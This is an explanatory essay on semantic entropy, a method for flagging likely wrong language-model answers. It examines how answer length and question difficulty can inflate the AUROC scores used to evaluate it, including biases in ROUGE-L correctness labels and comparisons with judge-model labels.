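# Answer length and question difficulty as confounds in semantic entropy's prediction of correct answers

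## What semantic entropy is and how its success is scored

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a language model's answers varies when the model answers the same question several times. The answers can differ because the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. Semantic entropy is low when the answers agree in meaning, whatever their wording, and high when they are spread across incompatible meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, developed it further.

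Researchers mainly use semantic entropy to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. Language models often produce fluent false statements, called hallucinations, and semantic entropy can help detect them without labelled examples of past mistakes. It works fairly well on standard sets of questions, but part of this success could come from other factors. Wrong answers may differ in length from right ones, some questions are harder than others, and automatic marking rules have quirks. Many researchers infer from the success that semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty, and these factors leave that inference open to challenge.

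### From sampled answers to one number

To calculate semantic entropy, a researcher first asks the model the same question about ten times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary somewhat. (Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens.) Kuhn and colleagues predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5, because samples were too similar at lower temperatures and less accurate at higher ones. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such settings.

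The method then groups the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers belong in the same group when each entails the other. Each answer is read together with the question, because an answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. A program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if it finds no match. A second language model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained for this task, while Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for their main experiments.

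Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgements by hand on each of two datasets and found about 93% and 95% of them correct. Farquhar and colleagues report one failure. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes gave just the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers were split into two groups and the model looked uncertain, although no two answers conflicted. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, describes the opposite mistake, in which the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system" in answers to a question about encephalitis, where the difference matters.

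The last step turns the groups into a number. Write p(c) for the share of probability that falls on group c. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over all groups c.

Semantic entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all the answers fall into one group, and for a given number of groups it is highest when their shares are equal.

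Researchers fill in p(c) in two ways. The probability-weighted form uses the probabilities P(s | x) that the model assigns to each sampled answer s, given the question x. It adds them up within each group and divides by the total:

p(c) = w(c) / Σ w, where w(c) is the sum of P(s | x) over the sampled answers in c.

The count-based or discrete form ignores those probabilities and takes the fraction of the samples that landed in the group:

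p(c) = n(c) / M, where n(c) is the number of samples in c and M the number of samples in all.

The discrete form suits commercial models that do not expose their token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the other form. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, call the two forms "rescaled" and "histogram" and reserve the name semantic entropy for the quantity both estimate. The real distribution over meanings covers every answer the model could give, and ten samples show only a small part of it.

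In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats, which looks like a good deal of doubt. Grouping the first two answers, which mean the same thing, lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

If a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and answers Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice, the count-based shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30. The weighted form also depends on the probability the model assigned to each answer. If the weights of the three groups came to 3.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the shares would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy would drop to 0.80.

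Suppose instead that the model answers "Sydney" all ten times. All ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. A model that answers "Canberra" ten times gets the same score. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so it can't distinguish a model that is always wrong from one that is always right.

In the weighted form, the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the answer grows, and longer answers tend to contribute more to entropy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the product with the geometric mean per token, which is called length normalisation. (This is why the weights in the example could exceed 1.) They grant that the step has little theoretical justification, and Ciosek and colleagues call it heuristic. Kuhn and colleagues had already stated the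 assumption behind it, that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They doubted that this always holds, and thought longer answers may well be more uncertain where the reference answers are very short. Length was therefore a known problem from the first paper on, at least for estimation.

The estimator in the 2023 paper averaged −ln p(c) over the groups, weighting them equally, whereas the one in the 2024 paper weights each group by its probability. OATML reports that the change gave much better results in practice.

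### The standard test

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that there are no ground-truth labels for uncertainty to compare a measure such as semantic entropy with. Researchers use correctness as a stand-in. If a model is more often wrong when it is uncertain, a good measure of uncertainty should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

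In the usual test, the model first answers each question once at low temperature (0.1 in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues), as an estimate of its best reply. An automatic rule, a person or a judge model (a second language model that compares the reply with the reference answer) then gives that reply a correctness label, right or wrong. Semantic entropy is computed from about ten more answers sampled at a higher temperature. The researcher then measures how well the entropy scores separate wrong answers from right ones over the whole dataset. Later critics kept this design. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates a range of hallucination detectors, also grades one answer at temperature 0.1 and draws ten samples at 1.0. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier graded an answer produced by beam search, a procedure that keeps several candidate continuations in play and favours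 the more probable ones.

The summary figure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its name comes from a graph, but it has a simpler meaning as a probability over pairs. Draw one wrong answer and one correct answer at random. Then

AUROC = P(the wrong answer has the higher score) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

A perfect predictor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. (Kuhn and colleagues swap correct and incorrect answers in their definition of the measure, but their results follow the usual convention.) For example, if three correct answers have entropies of 0, 0.33 and 1.03, and two wrong answers have entropies of 0 and 1.61, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer at 1.61 has higher entropy than all three correct ones, which scores 3 points. The wrong answer at 0 ties with one correct answer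 and has lower entropy than the other two, which scores half a point. The AUROC is 3.5/6, or 0.58, and would be 1 without the wrong answer at 0.

Ties matter here because ten samples can form only 42 combinations of group sizes. The discrete form therefore has at most 42 possible values, and every question on which all the samples agree has the value 0.

AUROC uses only the order of the entropy scores, so doubling or squaring every score would not change it. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a particular value, such as 1.03 nats, is an accurate measure of uncertainty. AUROC also depends on the correctness labels, so if they are wrong in some systematic way, it measures agreement with those errors too.

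### The results of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of openly available models, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. The model had to answer TriviaQA's trivia questions from memory, but it could read the passage that CoQA's conversational questions were about. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures word overlap using the longest common subsequence of the answer and the reference.

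For the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the model got 50.6% of the questions right, and 0.77 on CoQA, where it got 82.3% right. Length-normalised entropy, an older method that works on wordings and skips the grouping, scored only slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.75. Simply counting the groups scored 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into an average of 3.89 groups when the graded answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, which is the pattern semantic entropy relies on.

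Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand on each dataset. The ROUGE-L rule agreed with human marking for 96% of the TriviaQA answers and 89% of the CoQA answers. To see how much the AUROC depends on the labelling rule, they also recomputed it under other rules, including ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words.

| Rule for a correct answer | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: AUROC | CoQA: accuracy | CoQA: AUROC |
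|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 0.506 | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.767 |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 0.456 | 0.835 | 0.766 | 0.738 |
| ROUGE-1 above 0.5 | 0.457 | 0.835 | 0.768 | 0.740 |
| Exact match | 0.394 | 0.828 | 0.646 | 0.675 |

On TriviaQA, where answers are one or two words long, the choice of rule hardly matters. On CoQA, where answers are longer and more varied, the AUROC falls by nine points from the loosest rule to the strictest, and the lead over length-normalised entropy shrinks from 0.014 to 0.002. Kuhn and colleagues attribute this to exact matching, which they consider too strict for CoQA. That is a fair explanation, but the result is also an early sign that the label can change an uncertainty measure's score when answers vary in form. OATML also says that subtle bugs in token handling made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

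In the broader *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (school arithmetic). They put the questions to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The models answered in full sentences, about 96 characters long on average. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the datasets because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them.

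Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. An AUROC of 0.79 means that in roughly four out of five pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has the higher entropy, if half the ties count as successes. Entropy over wordings, which the paper calls naive entropy, averaged 0.691. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether a proposed answer is true, averaged 0.698, and a supervised classifier trained on the model's internal state averaged 0.687. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

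The labels in this study differ from the 2023 labels and vary between experiments. For the sentence-length answers behind the 0.790, GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Word overlap would have failed there because a full sentence shares too few of its words with a two-word reference. For a supplementary experiment with short phrases, Farquhar and colleagues used the SQuAD F1 score, another measure of word overlap, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.5. They also tested the discrete form on biographies of 21 little-known people written by GPT-4. They labelled 150 factual claims by hand and found 45 of them false, and semantic entropy again outperformed the other methods.

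Later papers often get these details wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* cites Farquhar and colleagues for a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, but that rule comes from Kuhn and colleagues. Santilli and colleagues' overview of earlier work lists a threshold of 0.5 for the 2023 paper and an F1 threshold of 0.3 for the 2024 one, the reverse of what the originals state. The errors matter because criticism of ROUGE-L labels applies directly to the 2023 results, whereas the headline figure in *Nature* relies on a judge model.

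### What the authors claimed

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes an incorrect one. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, from lies in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

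However, the test counts every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause. Farquhar and colleagues argue that their AUROC is therefore a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, since including consistent errors can only lower it. They also infer from the result that confabulations make up a large part of models' mistakes. Both arguments are reasonable only if nothing else raises the AUROC, such as wrong answers getting high entropies for reasons unrelated to arbitrariness, or a bias shared by the labels and the entropies.

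Researchers soon gave the number a stronger interpretation, as a sign of what a model knows. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that semantic entropy's success suggests language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal state. They reasoned that a model that knows the answer will give it every time, while one that doesn't may give a different answer on each run. By April 2026, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* was treating incompatible answers as a sign that the model lacks "a stable underlying semantic belief".

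### Confounds, and why predicting errors is weak evidence

Everyone agrees that the sampled answers vary and that the variation predicts errors. Concluding that the variation reflects uncertainty, knowledge or belief requires a further argument, because a confound could produce the same prediction. A confound is a third factor that influences both the entropy score and the correctness label, so that the two are correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated.

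Answer length is one possible confound. Long answers might split into more groups because they contain more details on which two samples can differ, and a marking rule based on word overlap might also mark them wrong more often. Question difficulty is another. The standard test grades one answer per question, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer involves two different questions, and a score can do well just by separating hard questions from easy ones.

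A score based only on question difficulty can reach a high AUROC. For example, half the questions in a dataset might be hard, with 80% of the answers wrong, and half easy, with 20% wrong. A score could assign 1 to every hard question and 0 to every easy one, without any sampling from the model. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer belongs to a hard question and the right answer to an easy one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two scores tie with probability 0.32, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, slightly higher than the figure for semantic entropy in *Nature*. Real questions don't divide this neatly, and the example proves nothing about semantic entropy, but it does show that an AUROC of about 0.8 is not enough to establish that a score tracks anything as specific as a model's uncertainty.

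Defenders of semantic entropy can reasonably argue that difficulty is not a confound when a question is hard because the model is uncertain about it, since difficulty is then the route by which uncertainty leads to errors. That may often be true, but answers can also vary for other reasons. "Name a bridge in Paris" has dozens of good answers. A model that knew the city perfectly would spread its samples over many groups, and a marking rule with one bridge as its reference would call most of them wrong. Semantic entropy would then predict the "errors" very well, even though the model knew the subject. Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not separate uncertainty that comes from limited information (epistemic uncertainty) from uncertainty in the data themselves (aleatoric uncertainty), so even on their own account a high value need not mean that the model lacks knowledge.

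Answer length and question difficulty cause different problems. If length distorts the correctness labels, the AUROC is inflated and semantic entropy is a worse error detector than it seems. If difficulty drives both the entropy and real mistakes, the AUROC is accurate, and semantic entropy is still useful for deciding which answers to double-check. But the AUROC is then not evidence that semantic entropy measures anything more than difficulty, because a score that tracked only difficulty would be expected to have the same AUROC.

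The comparisons in the two original papers do not settle the matter. Most of the baselines were other measures of uncertainty, and neither paper used answer length alone as a baseline. A more informative test would compare semantic entropy with predictors that use only length or only difficulty. It would then measure semantic entropy's incremental value, which is how much prediction improves when semantic entropy is added to a predictor that already has that information.

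## How answer length can bias both the score and the correctness label

Length is a confound if the uncertainty score tends to be higher for long answers and the marking rule also tends to reject them, whether or not they are true. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias, because the score and the errors of the correctness label depend on the same feature. In a 2025 Association for Computational Linguistics paper, they proved that mutual bias distorts AUROC and looked for it in a benchmark of eight uncertainty measures. Mutual bias raises semantic entropy's AUROC only if the label wrongly rejects long correct answers more often than short ones and semantic entropy rises with length. The evidence for the first condition is much stronger than for the second.

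### Why word-overlap labels reject long answers

ROUGE-L starts from the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. If the subsequence has m words, the answer n words and the reference r words, then

recall = m/r, precision = m/n, and F1 = 2m/(n + r).

Researchers usually base the correctness label on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An answer that contains the whole reference has m = r, so its F1 is 2r/(n + r). Each additional word lowers this score, even when it adds correct information.

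With "Paris" as the reference and a threshold of 0.3, the answer "Paris" scores 1 and passes. "The capital of France is Paris" has six words and scores 2/7, or 0.29, so the rule marks it wrong. In general, a correct answer that contains the reference passes a threshold t only if it has fewer than r(2/t − 1) words, where r is the number of words in the reference. For a one-word reference, the longest correct answer that can pass has 18 words at a threshold of 0.1, five at 0.3 and two at 0.5. These limits matter because most references in the usual question sets have only one or two words (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*).

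The rule also favours short answers by marking some wrong ones as correct. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1 October 1989", two of the three words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.67 and passes. The same wrong date in a twelve-word sentence with no other matching words scores 4/15, or 0.27, and fails.

ROUGE-L recall avoids the problem because its formula does not include n. But Santilli and colleagues point out that a model's response can be marked correct even if it lists several wrong answers next to the right one.

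How much this matters depends on how a model phrases its answers. The TriviaQA answers that Kuhn and colleagues graded were short enough to fall well within the limits, so the formula gives little reason to distrust that result. When a newer chat model answers the same questions in full sentences, however, the formula gives strong grounds for distrusting the same rule.

### How length can get into semantic entropy

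Length can affect semantic entropy through the probabilities of the sampled answers and through the way the method groups them.

The weighted form of semantic entropy without length normalisation weights each sampled answer by its probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. At 0.9 per token, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has 0.12. The method then divides by the total, which cancels any reduction that all the samples share and leaves only the differences between them. A group of longer answers therefore gets less weight than a group of shorter ones, even if both meanings appear equally often among the samples.

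Answer length can push semantic entropy in either direction. If the most common answer is also the longest, its share of the probability shrinks towards the others' and the entropy rises. But if ten long answers all disagree, their probabilities may differ by orders of magnitude. One answer can then take nearly all the probability, which lowers the entropy despite the disagreement.

Length normalisation replaces the product of token probabilities with an average per token, which can reverse the trend with length instead of removing it. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had the model Llama 3.1 8B translate, summarise and solve arithmetic problems, then fitted a straight line to each uncertainty measure against output length. Uncertainty based on the product rose with length. Perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities) and mean token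 entropy (the average spread of the model's predictions for the next token) fell with length, although averaging is meant to remove this dependence. The paper did not test semantic entropy, but the length-normalised form of semantic entropy uses the same kind of average.

The reversal probably occurs because most words in a long answer are easy to predict. In the earlier example, the model names Canberra five times in ten samples, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. If it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each answer is a single token, the weights of the three groups are 2.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the semantic entropy is 0.85 nats.

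Now suppose the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" instead, with one token per word and probability 1 for each of the first five. The product is still 0.5, but the geometric mean over six tokens is 0.89. For Sydney and Melbourne it is 0.82 and 0.76. Perplexity drops, as in the experiments above. Semantic entropy rises to 1.01 nats, because the weights per answer are now almost equal and the shares move towards the plain counts. The model's probabilities for the three cities have not changed. Real answers are messier, but the example shows how length normalisation could make semantic entropy rise with length.

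Answer length can also bias the score at the grouping step. A long answer has more places for a harmless extra detail, and one such detail can break entailment in one direction and split a group. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) gives three examples in which DeBERTa, the entailment model of the 2023 paper, separated two answers that a person would probably call equivalent. In one, the first answer describes mammals as warm-blooded with hair or fur, and the second adds "like humans and dogs". In another, the main difference between two answers about mitochondria is that one adds "in the body".

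Wrongly splitting answers that mean the same thing can raise the entropy a good deal. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) has an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three answers amount to Earth, two to Saturn and one to Mars, so correct grouping gives an entropy of 1.01 nats. Entailment clustering produced five groups, which raises the entropy to 1.56. For instance, it separated "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn" because only the first explicitly rules out Earth.

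These selected examples don't show how often such splits occur. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) report a broader pattern in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, the rank correlation between a question's average answer length and its number of groups was 0.83. Rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of values and runs from −1 to 1. This is a very strong relation, especially since the model's answers averaged only about four words across the study's five question sets. But it doesn't show that the extra groups are mistakes, because a model that doesn't know an answer may also write longer answers that really disagree.

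Grewal and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) instead of by entailment. On real Google queries, with a cut-off chosen separately for each method, semantic entropy accepted 56% to 67% of the correct answers, depending on the model, and the embedding method accepted 74% to 78%. They take this as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. However, the embedding method also accepted more of the wrong answers (22% to 33%, compared with 17% to 23% for semantic entropy), so part of the difference may come from a more lenient cut-off. They also labelled answers as correct when ROUGE-L was above 0.3, so answer length could still bias the comparison, even though they asked the models to be brief.

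In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept semantic entropy and changed only how answers were grouped. They combined exact matches, embeddings and entailment because they considered entailment alone fragile for answers of varying length. AUROC rose in all six of their settings. It rose by 0.016 to 0.042 when the models answered from memory, and by 0.116 and 0.173 when they could read a passage, where errors were rare and AUROC is therefore less reliable. If wrongly splitting equivalent answers contributed much to semantic entropy's apparent success, better grouping should have lowered AUROC. In these experiments, the wrong splits seem to act mostly as noise.

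The discrete form of semantic entropy removes only some of these effects of length. It needs no sequence probabilities, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out, so the shrinking product and the per-token average no longer affect the score. But it uses the same groups, so it keeps any wrong splits, along with real differences between long answers that contain more claims. Long answers can also leave nearly every sample in its own group, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the discrete form then approaches a constant and stops distinguishing between questions.

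The discrete form of semantic entropy, which doesn't use sequence probabilities, performs about as well as the weighted form. The two ways length can bias the score through probabilities therefore can't explain much of semantic entropy's success in the *Nature* paper. Length could still bias the score there by affecting how answers are grouped, although the paper used GPT-3.5 rather than DeBERTa to judge entailment.

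### What label errors do to AUROC

The proof by Santilli and colleagues asks what happens to AUROC when the correctness labels contain mistakes. Let A be the true AUROC, the one that perfect labels would give. The label's quality enters through two numbers:

TPR = the share of answers marked correct that really are correct,
TNR = the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong.

The paper's names TPR and TNR are misleading because they refer to what statisticians call the positive and negative predictive values. The paper conditions on the label, whereas in most fields the true positive rate conditions on the truth and is the share of correct answers that the label marks correct.

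First assume that the mistakes are independent of the score. More exactly, among the truly correct answers the label is no more likely to err on those with high uncertainty than on those with low uncertainty, and the same holds among the truly wrong ones. Now draw one answer that the label marks correct and one that it marks wrong. There are four possibilities:

- Both marks are right, with probability TPR × TNR. The answer marked wrong then has the higher score with probability A.
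- Both marks are mistaken, with probability (1 − TPR)(1 − TNR). The roles are reversed, so the probability is 1 − A.
- Both answers are in fact correct, with probability TPR × (1 − TNR). Neither has a reason to score higher, so the probability is 0.5.
- Both answers are in fact wrong, with probability (1 − TPR) × TNR, and the probability is again 0.5.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(TPR + TNR − 1).

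If A = 0.75, TPR = 0.9 and TNR = 0.8, the last factor is 0.7 and the measured value is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.675. (The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, but the same formula holds if ties count as half.)

The measured AUROC in this case moves towards 0.5 however many answers the researcher grades, as the paper's appendix shows, so the main text is too generous in calling it "noisy but unbiased". The ranking of methods stays the same as long as the factor TPR + TNR − 1 is positive, because this factor depends only on the label and shrinks every method's lead over chance in the same proportion. The gaps between methods also shrink. With a factor of 0.7, a true gap of 0.10 is measured as 0.07, which is harder to distinguish from sampling error.

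At about the same time, Ielanskyi and colleagues considered a label that flips at random with probability p. They found that a true AUROC of A is measured as A(1 − 2p) + p, which equals 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − 2p). The formula of Santilli and colleagues gives the same result when half the answers are correct, but implies a larger loss on easier question sets. If 90% of the answers are correct and the label flips 10% of the time, half of the answers marked wrong are really correct, and their formula multiplies A − 0.5 by 0.49 instead of 0.8.

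Mistakes in the correctness label can depend on the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues show that if the label tends to accept wrong answers when the score is low and reject correct answers when it is high, the measured AUROC is higher than it would be if the mistakes were independent of the score. With the opposite pattern, AUROC is lower. The distortion depends on the uncertainty method as well as the label, so it can change the order of the methods. Neither the label nor the score uses the other, so any dependence between the mistakes and the score must come from something in the question or the answer that affects both. Candidates include length and rare words, which can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce overlap with the reference.

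The proof shows the direction of the distortion but not its size, which depends on how strongly both the score and the labeling errors correlate with length. A toy example shows how large the distortion can be.

In a hypothetical set of 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, half of each group is long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so as an uncertainty score it has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labeling method marks every wrong answer and every long correct answer as wrong, only the 30 short correct answers are labeled correct. The 70 answers labeled wrong consist of 50 long and 20 short ones. Each of the 50 has a higher length score than every answer labeled correct, and each of the 20 ties with them. The measured AUROC is therefore (50 + 0.5 × 20)/70 = 0.857.

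A useful score that is unrelated to length and has a true AUROC of 0.8 would have a measured AUROC of 0.671, far below that of the worthless score. The label's mistakes are independent of this useful score, so the first formula applies, with TPR = 1 and TNR = 40/70. The measured AUROC could fall even further below the true one for a score that decreases with length, as perplexity often does. If the score were length in reverse, its AUROC would drop from 0.5 to 0.143.

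### The benchmark and the human labels

Santilli and colleagues then checked how much of this happens in practice. They used four chat models with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and four question sets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions). They told the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", the same instruction that Farquhar and colleagues gave for their main experiments. They tested eight uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy with and without length normalisation, and used DeBERTa to group the answers.

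Seven correctness functions, some used at several thresholds, produced eleven labels. Some functions count shared words. Others, such as BERTScore and SentenceBERT, compare embeddings of the answer and the reference. The last two are judge models. Qwen2.5-72B uses the prompt from the *Nature* paper, and AlignScore is a much smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another.

To find out which labels to trust, the researchers took 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each question set except SQuAD, and had people mark each answer four times. The annotators had to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge of the subject. Extra detail was acceptable if it didn't contradict the reference. The table gives the agreement between each label and the four sets of human marks as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for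 agreement no better than chance.

| Correctness label | Agreement with human marks (kappa) |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| SQuAD F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.9 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
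| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Another set of human marks | 0.83–0.86 |

The judge models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. A ROUGE-L F1 threshold of 0.5 is useless for these answers because, by the length formula, hardly any full sentence can reach it when the reference is one or two words, so nearly every answer gets the same label.

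No single threshold works for both datasets. On TriviaQA, agreement was 0.41 to 0.47 at a threshold of 0.1 and below 0.1 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, the higher threshold did better, with agreement of 0.38 to 0.48 compared with 0.10 to 0.13 at the lower one. A low threshold accepts long correct answers, but it also accepts wrong answers that happen to share a word with the reference, which probably lowered agreement on SimpleQA.

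The human study covers only one model's answers, and the judge is from the same model family, so the agreement might be lower elsewhere. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge model against people before using it on a new task.

Neither of the two original papers on semantic entropy used word overlap to grade full sentences, so the benchmark's criticism applies directly to later work that did and only indirectly to the original papers.

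### Where semantic entropy stands

Santilli and colleagues also report the rank correlation of each uncertainty measure with answer length and with each label. In their figure, negative sequence probability has a correlation of −0.9 with length, although their text says it rises with length. The figure therefore seems to treat the measures as confidence rather than uncertainty. The table below reverses the signs for length, so a positive number means more uncertainty for longer answers. In the other two columns, a positive number means uncertain answers are more often marked wrong.

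| Uncertainty measure | Answer length | ROUGE-L F1 above 0.3 | Qwen2.5-72B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sequence probability | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Naive entropy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Classifier trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
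| Mean token entropy | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The first two columns put the measures in the same order. The more a measure rises with length, the better it predicts the ROUGE-L label, and the two measures that fall most with length even seem to predict errors backwards. This is what mutual bias should look like. Under the judge model the order is quite different, and the measures most closely tied to length are among the weakest. The ROUGE-L label itself has a correlation of −0.6 with length, whereas the judge's label has one of 0.0. (Length alone, which the researchers included as a baseline, competes with the best methods under word-overlap labels and comes last under judge models.)

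Length-normalised semantic entropy rises only moderately with answer length, and the unnormalised form is nearly flat. This fits the Canberra example above but is the opposite of what we would expect if normalisation removed a length effect. The correlation can't show whether the rise comes from wrong splits, the per-token average or real disagreement in longer answers.

The same figures show roughly where semantic entropy ranks under all eleven labels. Under the eight labels that use ROUGE F1 scores, SQuAD F1 or embeddings, the length-normalised form has a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 and always ranks below negative sequence probability and the classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels. Under ROUGE-L recall, AlignScore and the judge model, its correlations are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Only the classifier trained on judge labels, which needs labelled data, beats it there, although perplexity and mean token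 entropy sometimes tie with it. Semantic entropy without normalisation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 under every label, so it barely predicts correctness in this benchmark.

These numbers are rounded to one decimal and are safer to compare within a column than across columns. For a single dataset without ties, the correlation between a score and a right-or-wrong label is (AUROC − 0.5) × √(12q(1 − q)), where q is the share of answers marked correct. When almost all answers are marked wrong, even a good measure has a small correlation with the label. If half the answers were marked correct, a correlation of 0.3 would mean an AUROC of about 0.67.

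In this benchmark, semantic entropy ranks best under a judge model and falls behind under ROUGE-L F1, the opposite of what we would expect if it owed its success to length-biased labels. The biased labels mainly help other measures, such as negative sequence probability, overtake it. The rankings don't show whether semantic entropy's own AUROC rises or falls, but *The Illusion of Progress* tests this directly by regrading the same answers.

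Ielanskyi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deliberately gamed the evaluation by choosing, for each uncertainty measure, the correctness label that made it look best. They counted how often each measure ranked in the top three with that label and with the average judgement of several judge models. Length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three 56% of the time with the judges' average, more often than any of the other 13 measures, and 67% of the time with its most favourable label. Semantic entropy without length normalisation rose from 13% to 33%, and answer length, used as a measure itself, rose from 31% to 56%. Choosing the label can make almost any measure look better, but length-normalised semantic entropy depends on that choice less than most measures do to rank well.

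Judge models remove most of the length bias, but other features can also bias both the score and the correctness label. For example, Abdaljalil and colleagues report that their measure beats semantic entropy by up to 9.3%. Their measure groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings. They also use embeddings to label correctness, counting an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference is above 0.95. The score and the label could easily share mistakes as a result.

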